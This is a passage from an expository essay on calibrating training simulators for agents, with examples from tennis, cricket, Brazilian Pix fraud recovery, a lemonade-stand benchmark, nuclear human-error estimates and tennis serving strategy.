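Table A gives the averages over all balls, but the player's records show Table B. 75% of the attacks are on easy balls, so the recorded win rate for attacks is 0.75 × 19% + 0.25 × 11% = 17%. A designer who copied the recorded rates would build Table B and train an agent that always attacks. Against real balls, this agent would win 47% of points, fewer than the player wins. Always playing safe would win 58%. More data would not help, because the recorded rates would converge to the wrong values.

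The designer could record whether each ball was easy or hard, count successes separately for each type, and make the type of ball part of the simulator's state. If the records don't show the type of ball, the designer could run a practice session where a coin toss decides which balls players attack.

A similar problem affects statistics about the score. Servers who reach 40–love, three points ahead and one from winning the game, are better than average. Tennis Abstract found that they win 65.0% of their service points, well above the usual rate. A simulator that copied the raw success rate at 40–love would treat the players' ability as an effect of the score. Tennis Abstract corrects for this by comparing each point with the same server's other points in the same match. This removes differences between players, but it could not remove differences between easy and hard balls, because those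 occur within a match.

### How PixSim was fitted and where it failed

In PixSim, four parameters went through formal fitting. Zeimarani and colleagues used bisection, which starts with a range for a parameter and runs the simulator at the midpoint. If the simulated statistic is too high, they drop the half of the range that would make it higher, and then repeat. Three of the parameters affect the same total, so they adjusted those in turn, twice over. Each step used the average of six runs with different random seeds, the starting values for the simulator's random draws. They then ran the simulator with six new seeds:

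| Parameter | Fitted value | Target for 2025 | Published | Simulated with new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of legitimate transfers that go to an account picked at random | 0.0357 | Share of claimed value returned through partial refunds | 0.0323 | 0.0315 |
| Chance that the receiving bank has already frozen the money as a precaution | 0.267 | Share of value recovered this way | 0.1774 | 0.1736 |
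| Share of mule accounts that are active | 0.0830 | Share of claimed value returned in full | 0.0573 | 0.0572 |
| Chance that criminals abandon a mule account after a report or block | 0.168 | Victims' transfers per mule account per month | 3.19 | 3.184 |

All four are within two standard errors of their targets. Runs with new seeds show that the match didn't depend on lucky random draws, but they add no new facts about Brazil. We would also expect any working fit with four adjustable parameters to match four targets.

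The full-scale simulator, with about 1.08 million accounts, gave a recovery rate of 0.096 for 2025, against a published 0.090. Zeimarani and colleagues point out that this difference is six times the spread between runs, so it is a real overshoot, though within their preset tolerance of 0.02. The central bank reports separately the value that banks could not return because the account was empty (0.523), because it was closed, or for other reasons. The simulator has one outcome for all of these, so Zeimarani and colleagues compare its figure, 0.595, with the published total, 0.613.

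The period from February to April 2026 was a harder test. New regulations let victims report fraud faster through their banking app and required the receiving bank to block money at once. Zeimarani and colleagues added these rules to the simulator without changing any parameters. The simulated recovery rate rose to 0.114, but the published rate was 0.142, so the simulator produced only about a third of the real increase. They report this as a misfit and did not retune the simulator afterwards.

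They give three reasons for leaving it. First, banks could adopt the new procedures at their own pace until May, so the published figures mix two sets of rules in unknown proportions. Second, no documented rule or combination of rules reproduced the figures. For example, making victims report faster could raise the recovery rate far enough, but it also doubled the share that banks recovered through precautionary freezes, which had matched before. Third, the cases themselves had changed. The number of full refunds fell by 32%, while the average full refund rose from 604 to 1,574 reais. The simulator keeps the same population of frauds throughout, so it can't produce such a change.

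Users learn more from the mismatch with the 2026 figures than from the 2025 match, because nobody had tuned the simulator to the 2026 figures. The mismatch is a reason not to rely on the simulator's recovery rates after a change in regulations. Adjusting a parameter to force a match would have hidden this problem.

Another experiment showed that the simulator could match the 2025 figures even with unrealistic accounts. The fitted mules do little except receive and forward money, which makes them too easy for the receiving bank to recognise. Zeimarani and colleagues tried recruiting mules from accounts with ordinary activity and balances instead. These mules were harder to recognise, but the recovery rate jumped to 0.79 because blocked accounts now held ordinary savings. Neither version gets both the accounts and the recoveries right. Zeimarani and colleagues acknowledge that other combinations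 of balances, activity and reporting might reproduce the same totals.

The paper's main comparison depends on numbers that have no outside statistic to match. With six analysts, a rule with fixed cut-offs for holding and blocking transfers lost 12% of the victims' money, while a rule that holds fewer transfers when the analysts' queue is long lost 22%. With three analysts, the two rules did about equally well. The six minutes allowed per case affects how quickly the queue grows, and the analysts' accuracy affects how much a review achieves. Both numbers are listed as assumptions in the register, so a reader can see what to vary before trusting the comparison.

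### Correct frequencies with missing dependence

A simulator can have the right probability for every step and still give wrong results over many steps, as Mishra's cricket study shows. In the second half of a Twenty20 match, the batting team has 120 balls to pass the other team's score, and its innings ends early if it loses ten wickets. Mishra used past matches to estimate the chance of each outcome of the next ball, from no runs to six runs or a wicket. These chances depend on the stage of the innings, the wickets left and the required run rate (the runs needed per six-ball over). Working backwards from the final ball gives the chance of winning from every position.

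The model's frequencies for single balls were nearly perfect. Mishra measured the error by total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It was below 0.02 at every required run rate, so no set of outcomes was off by as much as two percentage points. The chances of winning were much worse:

| Runs needed per over | Average chance of winning in the model | Matches actually won |
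|---|---|---|
| 6 to 8 | 78.5% | 75.3% |
| 8 to 10 | 44.7% | 51.8% |
| 10 to 12 | 18.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 to 14 | 8.0% | 16.5% |

These figures come from the same matches as the frequencies, so a change in the game can't explain the gap. The model overestimates the chance of winning easy chases and underestimates it for hard ones.

In the model, the next ball depends only on the current position, not on how the last few balls went. In real matches, a ball that brings more runs than expected tends to be followed by others like it, for about three to five balls. These good spells, and the bad ones, make the final score vary more, so teams win more hard chases and lose more easy ones than the model predicts.

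Some of this could reflect a good pitch or weak bowling that affects a whole innings. To check, Mishra shuffled the balls within each innings, which keeps its overall conditions but destroys the order. The correlation between neighbouring balls was 0.044 in the real order and 0.008 after shuffling, so conditions shared by the whole innings explain only about 18% of it. Wickets did not come in clusters, and a wicket straight after another was slightly less likely than the model assumed.

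Mishra then restored the dependence between balls by building simulated innings from blocks of up to 20 consecutive balls from real matches, which left the frequencies of single outcomes almost unchanged. The average gap between predicted and actual win rates fell by 26%, from 6.1 to 4.5 percentage points. Mishra treats this as the minimum effect of dependence, because the simulation loses it wherever two blocks join. The argument that dependence also explains the rest of the gap relies on ruling out other causes.

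The tennis simulator similarly assumes that one shot affects the next only through the 18 state numbers, and that no player has an off day. If real players have good and bad spells, a small advantage per point would add up too reliably over a simulated match, even if the simulator matched the frequency of every shot perfectly. A designer can catch this by adding targets that cover longer stretches of play, such as how often a player who loses the first set wins the match, or how much the number of games won varies between matches.

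Adding the missing dependence to the state may be difficult. In cricket, the obvious candidate is how long the batter has been playing, but Mishra found that adding it to a flexible statistical model did not improve its predictions.

### Formal calibration methods

Statisticians and economists have developed several methods for the fitting that designers do by hand. Someone still has to choose the targets, but these methods show more clearly how far the targets determine the simulator's parameters.

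The method of simulated moments comes from econometrics, where "moments" are summary statistics such as averages and variances. It searches for the parameters that minimise a weighted sum of squared differences between the simulated and real statistics. Statistics that can be estimated precisely from the data usually get more weight. A designer who tunes a simulator by hand makes the same trade-offs between statistics, but does so by eye and seldom writes them down.

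This method needs at least as many informative targets as parameters. The two-shot rally had four parameters and two targets, so the search would find many equally good tables. Two more targets, the share of points that end on a safe shot and the share of those points that the player wins, would determine all four numbers. When there are more targets than parameters, the method can also test whether any setting of the parameters matches all the targets within sampling error. If none does, the structure is probably wrong. When the targets determine the parameters, the method also gives standard errors for the parameters.

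Approximate Bayesian computation keeps many parameter sets instead of one. The designer states a range of plausible values for each parameter, giving some values more weight if there is reason to. A computer draws thousands of parameter sets from these ranges, runs the simulator with each and keeps the sets whose outputs come close enough to the targets. The kept sets show roughly how likely different values are, given the targets and the designer's starting assumptions.

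For the two-shot rally, suppose the draws come evenly from the tables on a straight line between A and B. All of them match the targets, so the designer keeps them all. Always playing safe is best in half of them, and always attacking is best in the other half. The designer would learn that the data give no reason to prefer either shot, which a single hand-tuned table would not have shown. The method takes a lot of computing time when a simulator is slow, or when it has so many parameters that very few random draws match every target. The results also depend on how closely a draw must match the targets to be kept.

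History matching, which engineers developed for models of oil reservoirs, rules out parameter sets that fit the real statistics poorly. For each set, designers divide the difference between the simulated and real statistic by the uncertainty in that difference, which includes measurement error, random variation between runs and an allowance for the simulator being a simplified model. They commonly discard sets with a result above 3. They then explore the remaining sets more closely and repeat the process, often replacing a slow simulator with a fast statistical approximation. Sometimes no set remains, which suggests that the simulator's structure needs to change.

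PixSim's recovery rate for 2025 shows how much the allowance for simplification matters. The simulated rate was 0.006 too high, and the spread between runs was 0.001. Without an allowance, the ratio of error to spread is 6, which would rule out the fitted parameters. With an allowance of 0.01, the ratio is about 0.6, and the parameters are easily accepted. The right allowance can't be calculated from the same data, but the designer has to state one, and a reader can disagree with it.

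Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan went further in 2001 and made the simulator's own error part of the statistical model:

real measurement = simulator output + discrepancy + measurement error

The discrepancy term is the error that remains even with the best possible parameters, and it can vary with the conditions. In the cricket model, it would be about −3 percentage points for chases that need 6 to 8 runs per over and +11 for those that need 10 to 12. Without this term, fitting may push the parameters to wrong values to compensate for something missing from the simulator's structure. An analyst can also use the estimated discrepancy to correct the simulator's predictions under similar conditions.

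The drawback is that the data may fit equally well with one set of parameters and a small discrepancy or with another set and a larger one. To separate them, the analyst needs outside knowledge about the parameters or about how the simulator is likely to be wrong. The correction also applies to outputs, while an agent in training learns from individual steps. Mishra makes a related point about cricket. Adjusting the predicted chances of winning afterwards would make them more accurate, but they would no longer follow from the probabilities of the next ball. The adjustment would not add spells to the simulated balls on which an agent practises.

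## Multiplicative modifiers and what they rule out

Base probabilities describe an average situation, so the designer still has to decide how tiredness, a strong opponent or a busy hour changes them. Designers most often multiply them by a factor, as the tennis simulator does four times for every shot. The factor changes how often the agent succeeds, but if it is the same for all actions, it usually doesn't change which action is best, so the agent has no reason to adapt to the situation the factor represents.

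### Why a common factor cancels

Consider a player who hits the same shot throughout a rally. Let w be the base probability that the shot wins the point and l the probability that it loses the point. A modifier m multiplies w and leaves l alone. Each shot then wins with probability m × w and loses with probability l. Otherwise the rally continues and the player faces the same chances again. The player eventually wins the point with probability m × w / (m × w + l). The odds of winning, which are the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing, are:

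odds = m × (w / l)

The modifier multiplies the odds of every shot by the same amount, so a shot that is best at one value of m is best at all of them. Mixing shots doesn't help either, because the odds of a mixture lie between those of its best and worst shots. The rally rows of the tennis table give these results:

| Shot | w / l | Points won at m = 0.8 | At m = 1 | At m = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
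| Neutral rally shot | 1.29 | 50.7% | 56.3% | 60.7% |
| Defensive lob | 1.20 | 49.0% | 54.5% | 59.0% |
| Approach to the net | 1.08 | 46.3% | 51.9% | 56.4% |
| Aggressive groundstroke | 1.07 | 46.0% | 51.6% | 56.1% |

This calculation assumes that when m is below 1, the win probability it removes is added to the probability that the rally continues. If it is added to the probability of losing the point instead, the odds become m × w / [l + (1 − m) × w]. These odds also rise with w / l, so the order of the shots stays the same.

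The result also assumes that m stays constant for the rest of the rally. If m is about to fall, the player has a reason to finish the point now. Suppose the player would win a continued rally with probability V. A shot then changes the chance of winning by m × w × (1 − V) − l × V. Let r be the base odds of the best repeated shot, and let k be the later value of m divided by its present value. The best shot now is the one with the highest value of:

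w − k × r × l

When k is 1, the modifier drops out. With the tennis numbers, r is 9/7. An aggressive groundstroke becomes the best choice only if k is below 0.68, which means m is about to fall by more than 32%. A lob becomes the best choice only if m is about to rise by more than a sixth. The rally-length modifier never falls by more than 5%, so it can't change the best shot. The same formula covers serves and returns, where m drops out as long as the same value applies to the rally that follows.

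Fatigue is slightly different because the agent's own shots affect it. An aggressive groundstroke adds 0.010 more fatigue than a lob, which lowers the win probability of later shots by at most about 0.3%. This gives the agent a small reason to save effort, although the effect builds up over a match.

A shaped reward can invalidate the result, because the agent no longer maximises its chance of winning. Suppose the tennis reward kept only its basic values for winning, losing and continuing a point, plus its two bonuses for aggressive shots. Without discounting, repeated lobs would earn more than repeated aggressive groundstrokes when m is below 1.25, and less when m is above 1.25. The fatigue modifier can reach 1.3, so the bonuses could give the agent a reason to change its shots as its opponent tires, even though that reason has nothing to do with how tired players lose points.

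### The tennis agent's shots

Mohan tested the trained agent against opponents of five skill levels, for 50 matches each, and recorded how often it chose the two most defensive shots:

| Opponent skill | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked returns, share of all returns | 95.1% | 94.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.3% |
| Lobs, share of rally shots | 60.5% | 63.4% | 62.4% | 63.6% | 60.7% |

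The shares hardly move and show no trend, as the cancellation result would predict, but they are weak evidence for it. Opponent skill is not among the 18 numbers that the agent observes, so the agent couldn't have adapted to it directly even if the best shot had depended on it. The five columns show one fixed policy with a skill modifier that only moves from 1.075 to 0.975. A better test would use a wider range of modifiers and either train a separate agent at each skill level or add opponent skill to the state.

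The cancellation result shows that the best shot stays the same, not that the agent found it. Neutral rally shots give the best chance of winning a rally, yet the agent chose them only 6–8% of the time. Lobs and aggressive groundstrokes made up almost all the rest, which suggests that the shaped reward influenced its choices.

Mohan also reports that the agent especially favours lobs when its fatigue passes about 0.6 or when a rally lasts longer than eight to ten shots. In the simulator, fatigue lowers the chance of winning with a lob by the same proportion as with an attack or any other shot. The preference must therefore come from something else, such as the bonus for winning long rallies, the lower effort of a lob or imperfect learning.

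### Prices that never need to change

The same cancellation occurs in simulated businesses. Vyas (2025), in *LemonadeBench*, tested whether language models, the programs behind chatbots, can run a simulated lemonade stand for 30 days. Each morning, the model buys supplies, sets one price for the day and chooses its opening hours. It doesn't see the demand formula, which is:

cups sold per hour = (50 − 10 × price) × hourly multiplier × random factor

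The hourly multiplier stands for foot traffic and ranges from 0.3 at 6 a.m. to 1.5 at noon. The random factor lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and averages 1. Opening costs $5 an hour. If p is the price and c is the cost of the ingredients for one cup, the expected profit in an hour is:

profit = multiplier × (50 − 10p) × (p − c) − 5

Profit is highest where a small change in price makes no difference, which happens when 50 + 10c − 20p = 0. The best price is therefore:

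p = (5 + c) / 2

The multiplier has dropped out. The ingredients are a cup at $0.05, a lemon at $0.20, sugar at $0.10 and water at $0.02, which makes c = $0.37 and the best price about $2.69 at every hour of the day:

| Hour | Multiplier | Profit at $2.00 | Profit at $2.69 | Profit at $3.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 a.m. | 0.3 | $9.67 | $11.08 | $9.54 |
| 9 a.m. | 0.8 | $34.12 | $37.87 | $33.78 |
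| Noon | 1.5 | $68.35 | $75.39 | $67.72 |
| 8 p.m. | 0.4 | $14.56 | $16.44 | $14.39 |

The benchmark therefore can't test whether a language model knows how to vary prices over the day. Allowing a different price for each hour would not help, since the best price is the same every hour. Days differ only in supply costs, which vary by up to 10% and move the best price between $2.67 and $2.70, so the pricing task amounts to finding one number by trial and error.

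The choice of opening hours is just as simple. At the best price, an hour with a multiplier of 1 earns $53.59 before the $5 opening cost, so opening is profitable whenever the multiplier is above 5 / 53.59, or about 0.09. The lowest multiplier is 0.3. Even at 6 a.m., opening is profitable at any price between about $0.77 and $4.60, provided the stand has enough stock. The best schedule is therefore always to open for all 15 hours, and the multipliers matter only through their total of 13.1, which determines how much the stand sells in a day. A designer who wanted opening hours to be a real decision could raise the cost to $30 an hour. The best schedule would then be to close at 6 a.m., 7 a.m. and 8 p.m.

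Vyas ran five OpenAI models once each. Their profits ranged from $1,191 to $13,301, compared with about $18,811 for the best strategy. All five charged too little, with average prices between $1.00 and $2.24, and they opened for 238 to 360 of the 450 available hours. The weakest model lost most of its possible profit by running out of stock. The scores show differences in how well the models bought supplies and learned from past sales, although one run per model leaves a lot to chance. They don't measure how well the models would handle a market where the best price changes.

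The best price can change with the hour only if the simulator includes something the multiplier can't represent. For example, customers at some hours might care less about price than customers at others. If the formula at noon were (50 − 8 × price), the best noon price would be $3.31. The stand might also have a limit on how fast it can serve. If it could pour only 25 cups an hour, the best noon price would be $3.33, because the usual price would attract about 35 customers.

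Limited stock can have the same effect. In *Dynamic Pricing with Variable Order Sizes* (2018), a seller has a fixed stock to sell by a deadline. Demand is a(t) × price^(−ε), where a(t) varies over time and ε measures how sharply demand falls as the price rises. Although a(t) only multiplies demand, the best price still changes. A unit sold now can't be sold later, so the true cost of selling it depends on the demand still to come. The lemonade stand can restock every morning at a known price, so this effect arises only if it buys too little for the day.

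### Products that grow too large

Multiplying several factors can produce results the designer never intended. Each modifier in the tennis simulator looks mild, but together they can lower or raise the win probability by 40%. Ten factors of 0.9 would reduce a probability to about a third of its base value. Enough factors above 1 can push the result past 1, which is not a valid probability.

Nuclear safety engineers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they estimate human error in much the same way. Whaley, Kelly and colleagues (2011), in *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance*, explain a method written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An analyst starts with a base error probability, such as 0.001 for pressing a button, and multiplies it by factors for eight conditions, including stress, training and available time. Suppose the base probability is 0.01 and three conditions have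 factors of 5, 5 and 10. The product is 2.5, which is impossible. For such cases, the guidance replaces the product with this formula, where N is the base probability and F is the combined factor:

error probability = N × F / [N × (F − 1) + 1]

This formula gives 0.72. It multiplies the odds of an error by F instead of multiplying the probability, so the result always stays below 1. But switching to it only when the product exceeds 1 creates a jump. With a base of 0.01, a combined factor of 99 gives an error probability of 0.99, while a factor of 101 triggers the switch and gives 0.505, so slightly worse conditions would appear to nearly halve the risk. A simulator should use the odds formula everywhere or not at all, since a learning agent could find and exploit the jump.

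Little evidence in this field supports multiplying the modifiers. Baweja, Coles and colleagues (2023), in *Human Reliability Analysis Methods for Calculating Effects of Performance Influencing Factors*, reviewed the main methods and interviewed eight specialists, most of whom had developed one. The specialists generally described multiplication as a historical convention. Experiments on combined conditions, such as heat and noise, mostly suggested that the effects add up. Adding the increases from a factor of 5 and a factor of 3 gives 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, whereas multiplying the factors gives 15. Baweja and colleagues don't consider the question settled, because many of the studies covered only one or two conditions. The difference may not affect an agent's choice of action, because a factor of 7 that applies to all actions cancels just as a factor of 15 does.

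Many programs handle impossible probabilities by clipping, which means reducing any value above a limit to that limit. Clipping can unintentionally change which action is best. Suppose a bold shot has a 60% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, while a careful shot has chances of 36% and 20%. The bold shot has better odds of winning against losing, 2.0 compared with 1.8. A modifier of 1.5 would raise the win probabilities to 90% and 54%, but the bold shot's 30% chance of losing limits its win probability to 70%. After clipping, the bold shot's odds are 2.3 and the careful shot's are 2.7, so an agent would learn to play carefully when conditions are favourable. A designer can catch this by counting how often the program clips a value during training.

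### Counting the same cause twice

Multiplying factors also assumes that each one represents a separate cause. Whaley and colleagues warn that an analyst might penalise a long, complex task once for complexity and again for lack of time, even though time is short only because the task is complex. They advise choosing the main cause unless both clearly matter in their own right. Most of the specialists Baweja and colleagues interviewed believed that such conditions depend on one another, although most of the methods treat them as independent.

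In a sports simulator, this mistake is easy to make with real data. Suppose tiredness reduces a player's success rate to 80% of its normal value, and rally length has no effect of its own. Players are tired for 75% of shots in long rallies and 25% of shots in short ones. The average success rate is then 85% of a fresh player's rate in long rallies and 95% in short ones. A designer who looked at each factor separately would find a modifier of 0.80 for tiredness and 0.85 / 0.95 = 0.89 for long rallies. Multiplying them would give a tired player in a long rally 0.72 of the normal success rate, instead of the correct 0.80. Counting successes separately for all four combinations of tiredness and rally length would reveal the error.

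### Forms that let the best action change

One alternative is to add effects on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of an event with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). The designer starts with the log-odds of the base probability, adds a positive or negative number for each condition, and converts the total back to a probability, which always lies between 0 and 1. Each condition still has one number, so this method needs no more data than plain multipliers.

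A multiplicative modifier can still cancel when there are three possible outcomes, as in the tennis rally. Suppose the designer multiplies the odds of winning against the other two outcomes by the same factor for every shot, and scales the probabilities of those outcomes down in proportion. The ratio of wins to losses then changes by that factor for every shot, so the best shot stays the same.

When successes have different values, a common shift in log-odds can change the best action. Suppose a basketball player makes 52% of two-point shots and 36% of three-point shots. The three-pointer is worth more on average, 1.08 points against 1.04. If a good defence halves the odds of both, the success rates fall to 35% and 22%, and the two-pointer becomes the better choice, at 0.70 points against 0.66. A plain multiplier applied to both success rates would keep the three-pointer ahead against every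 defence. The designer needs evidence for choosing one form over the other, because the choice determines the agent's strategy.

A more direct solution is to give each action its own modifier. Suppose a tennis opponent struggles with fast balls, so that the aggressive groundstroke wins 40% more often and the neutral shot only 5% more often. The odds become 1.49 for the groundstroke and 1.35 for the neutral shot, so attacking is now the better choice. This is an interaction, because the effect of the situation depends on the action. An agent can learn to adapt only if the simulator contains effects like this.

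Estimating an interaction takes much more data than estimating an overall effect. For example, a designer needs about 2,500 shots to estimate how much tiredness lowers a success rate near 50%, with a standard error of two percentage points, if players are tired for half of the shots. The designer needs about 10,000 shots, divided evenly among the four combinations, to estimate with the same precision whether tiredness lowers the success rate of attacks more than that of safe shots. Interactions are also often smaller than overall effects, so they may need even greater precision.

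*HoopMind* (Gong, Guo and Ding, 2026) describes a basketball planner that recommends where to attack a particular opponent. For each of 14 areas of the court, it uses log-odds to combine the attacker's success rate with the rate that the opponent allows. One way to do this is to multiply the two odds and divide by the league's odds for that area. An attacker who makes 40% from an area where the league makes 35% and the opponent allows 30% would then make about 35%. Because opponents differ in the rates they allow across the court, the best place to shoot can change from one opponent to another.

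The dataset has 4.23 million shots from 21 seasons, but an estimate for one team in one area uses only a small part of it. The 2023–24 season has about 218,000 shots, of which 11.2% came from mid-range. Dividing these among 30 teams and five mid-range areas leaves about 160 shots for each estimate, with a standard error of almost four percentage points. Gong and colleagues therefore pull each estimate towards the league average by adding 100 hypothetical shots at the league's rate. A team that allowed 30 successes in 60 attempts, where the league average is 40%, would get an estimate of 44% instead of 50%. This makes the estimates more stable but also makes opponents look more alike when data is scarce.

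A test of predictive accuracy may not reveal a missing interaction. Gong and colleagues compared a neural network that takes the shooter and the defending team into account with a model that uses only the league average for each area. Given one successful shot and one miss, the network assigned the higher probability to the successful shot 64.6% of the time, compared with 63.1% for the simple model. The difference is small, but using the simple model would lead to the same advice for every team against every opponent.

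### Products that compete for customers

Simulated shops raise a further problem when they sell several products. If each product has its own demand formula, adding a second drink to the menu takes no customers away from the first. A choice model corrects this by simulating how a customer picks one option from those available. In the simplest version, the multinomial logit model, each product has a score that falls as its price rises. The chance that a customer buys product j is:

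exp(score of j) / [1 + sum of exp(score) over all products]

The 1 stands for buying nothing. If lemonade has a score of 0 and is the only product, half the customers buy it. If the stand adds iced tea with the same score, a third of customers buy each drink. The share of customers who buy a drink rises from a half to two thirds, but lemonade loses a third of its sales. With two separate formulas, each drink would sell to half the customers, as if the tea had taken no customers from lemonade.

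To fit such a model, the designer needs records from periods with different prices or products. It also helps to know how many people left without buying anything, which ordinary sales records don't show. A logit model for ten products has about 20 numbers, with a base appeal and a price sensitivity for each product. In the more flexible Markov chain choice model, customers who can't get their first choice move to another product or leave, with probabilities that depend on what they wanted. This model needs about 100 numbers for ten products.

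Even a detailed choice model doesn't make the best price depend on the time of day. *Revenue Management Under the Markov Chain Choice Model* (2022) proves that, in a planning problem where customers' arrival rate varies over time but their preferences do not, changing prices during the period brings in no more revenue than keeping them constant. To test time-of-day pricing, a designer would have to change something else, such as the mix of customers or the amount of stock.

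### When a plain multiplier is enough

A plain multiplier is a good choice when the effect is proportional. Twice as many people walking past a stand should buy about twice as many drinks if they are otherwise similar, and a designer can estimate foot traffic by counting. In LemonadeBench, the multiplier doesn't change the best price, but it does change how many lemons the stand should buy.

For rare events, multiplying the probability is almost the same as multiplying the odds. A factor of 1.5 raises a probability of 2% to 3.0% either way. The choice matters more for common events. The same factor raises a probability of 60% to 90% when applied to the probability, but only to 69% when applied to the odds.

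Plain multipliers also suit a designer who only wants to make a task easier or harder, or who has too little data to estimate interactions. In the second case, the designer can assume one interaction, list it in the parameter register and run the simulator with several values for it. The most useful interaction to add is the one the claim depends on, such as an effect of fatigue on attacking shots if the claim is that the agent learned to manage its energy.

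A designer can check for cancellation before training anything. For each modifier, the designer sets the others to 1 and works out the best action at that modifier's lowest and highest values. If the best action is the same at both, only some other mechanism in the simulator could support a claim that the agent learned to adapt to that condition.

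## Standing in for opponents who are not modelled

A modifier can represent a strong opponent the same way it represents a hot day, as a factor that makes winning harder. But an opponent also notices what the agent is doing and tries to counter it. Including or omitting that response is a structural assumption, so a designer can't add the response by raising the opponent's skill from 0.50 to 0.60.

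Designers use six main kinds of stand-in opponent. The table lists them roughly from the least responsive to the most:

| Stand-in | What it does | What an agent can learn | What an agent can't learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed probability | Produces each outcome at a set rate | Which action works best on average | To avoid being predictable |
| Intensity map | Assigns a set effort to each action | To save its own energy | To tire the other side |
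| Scripted bot | Follows written rules | To beat those rules | To beat different rules |
| Replayed recording | Repeats what someone once did | To fit in with events it doesn't affect | How others would respond to it |
| Model fitted to data | Behaves as people did in the records | To do well against past habits | What happens when those habits change |
| Learning opponent | Changes its behaviour to win more | To avoid weaknesses that this opponent can find | How people in particular play |

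A simple stand-in is good enough when the agent's best action doesn't depend on what the opponent expects. When it does, as with a tennis serve, the agent can learn the wrong strategy from a fixed opponent even if every number in the simulator is accurate.

### A serving example

Suppose a tennis server can aim wide or down the centre line, and the returner has to guess the direction in advance. The server wins 70% of points when the guess is wrong and 50% when it is right. If the returner covers the wide side 40% of the time and the centre 60%, a wide serve wins 0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 70% = 62% of points, and a centre serve wins 58%. An agent that trains against this returner should therefore learn to serve wide every time.

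A returner who adapts would soon cover the wide side on every point, and the agent would then win only 50%. A server who picks a side at random, with equal chances, wins 60% whatever the returner does:

| Server's habit | Returner covers wide 40% of the time | Returner covers wide 50% of the time | Returner adapts fully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always wide | 62% | 60% | 50% |
| Wide 60% of the time | 60.4% | 60% | 58% |
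| Wide half of the time | 60% | 60% | 60% |

A more accurate coverage rate for the fixed returner would not solve the problem, because the agent has a reason to mix its serves only if the returner reacts to them. If the returner covers the wide side 49% of the time, a wide serve wins 60.2% of the time and a centre serve 59.8%, so always serving wide is still best. At exactly 50%, every pattern of serves wins 60% of the time, so mixing has no advantage.

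### What professional servers do

In game theory, two players are in equilibrium when neither could do better by changing only their own strategy. In the example, this happens when both choose each side half of the time. Researchers can check two of the theory's predictions against match records. Both directions of serve should win equally often, because otherwise the server would use the better one more. The direction of each serve should also be independent of earlier serves, because the returner could exploit a pattern.

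*Minimax Play at Wimbledon* (Walker and Wooders, 2001) tested these predictions on 40 sets of first serves from major tournaments. Each set contained one player's first serves to one side of the court in one match. The win rates were consistent with the theory, which had usually failed in laboratory experiments. But the players switched direction more often than they would have if they had served at random.

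Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023) reached a similar conclusion about win rates in a much larger study, *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, which used nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches. Men's win rates were very close to the theory's predictions, and women's were somewhat less close. Higher-ranked players also followed the theory more closely than lower-ranked ones, so a returner who responds perfectly is a better stand-in for a top professional than for a club player.

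These results are a problem for anyone who fits a fixed returner to match data. If both directions win equally often in real matches, any difference in a single player's records is mostly chance. With 200 serves in each direction and a true win rate of 60% for both, the standard error of the difference is about five percentage points. The agent would always serve in whichever direction happened to do better in the data, and would gain an advantage in the simulator that doesn't exist in real matches.

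The excess switching may occur because a serve works slightly less well when the returner has just seen it. A simulated returner with no memory can't reproduce this effect, however well its average success rates match the data.

### The tennis opponent

The opponent in the tennis simulator is mainly a fixed probability. Over its whole scale of skill, from 0.35 to 0.60, the skill modifier falls only from 1.075 to 0.95. For a player who repeats the neutral rally shot, this lowers the share of rallies won from 58% to 55%. The trained agent's results at the five skill levels that Mohan tested were:

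| Opponent skill | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill modifier | 1.075 | 1.05 | 1.025 | 1 | 0.975 |
| Matches won | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| Points won on serve | 67.5% | 66.8% | 66.3% | 65.0% | 63.0% |
| Points won on return | 57.1% | 54.8% | 53.9% | 52.6% | 52.8% |

Mohan interprets the steady match results as strong generalisation, because the agent had never trained against an opponent above skill 0.50. But the step from 0.50 to 0.55 changes the win probability of each shot by only 2.5%. Small differences also barely show in tennis match results, because a modest advantage on each point adds up over a match. If points are independent, a player with the agent's figures would win about 99% of matches against an opponent of skill 0.50 and about 98% at 0.55, and Mohan observed the latter. The share of points won, which falls as the opponent's skill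 rises, is therefore more informative than the match results.

The published table can also be used to estimate how skilled the opponent would have to be to win half of the matches. Suppose the agent plays as usual, with flat wide serves, blocked returns, and rallies of mostly lobs and aggressive groundstrokes. If the modifier shifts win probability to longer rallies, it would have to be about 0.70, which means a skill of 1.1. If it shifts that probability to lost points instead, the skill would have to be about 0.83. Both skills are far above the top of the scale, so none of the tests used an evenly matched opponent.

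The small range also casts doubt on Mohan's conclusion that the gradual increase in difficulty was essential. Mohan bases this on the fact that agents trained against skill 0.50 from the start won only 15% of their matches, while the final agent, which began at 0.40, won almost all of its matches. But moving from 0.40 to 0.50 lowers a neutral player's share of rallies only from 57.4% to 56.3% under the printed formula. That change seems too small to explain the difference in results, and the failed runs may have had another cause, such as an earlier version of the program.

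Because of the intensity map, the agent also can't tire its opponent by making it run. Mohan suggests dividing the court into a coarse grid and making fatigue depend on the distance each player runs. This would add the missing tactic, but the other fatigue numbers would also have to change. Suppose running added 0.010 to the opponent's fatigue with each of six shots per point. The opponent's fatigue would reach the maximum of 1 during the sixth point, when the agent's would be about 0.3 lower, and the agent's would also reach 1 by the eighth. With the current fatigue modifier, the tactic would raise the agent's win probability by about a tenth at most, and only for a few points.

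The opponent's lack of memory probably matters most for the serve, which the agent hit flat and wide 88–92% of the time. In the serving example, a player who serves wide 90% of the time would win only 52% of points against a returner who has noticed the pattern.

The designer could make the returner adapt with a simple rule instead of a second learning agent. The returner would cover the wide side as often as the agent has used it in its last 20 serves, and a correct guess would lower the server's chance of winning. Those 20 serves, or a summary of them, would have to become part of the state because they would affect what happens next. The designer would also need two new numbers, the length of the returner's memory and the benefit of a correct guess, and should try several values for each.

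### Attackers in cyber-defence simulators

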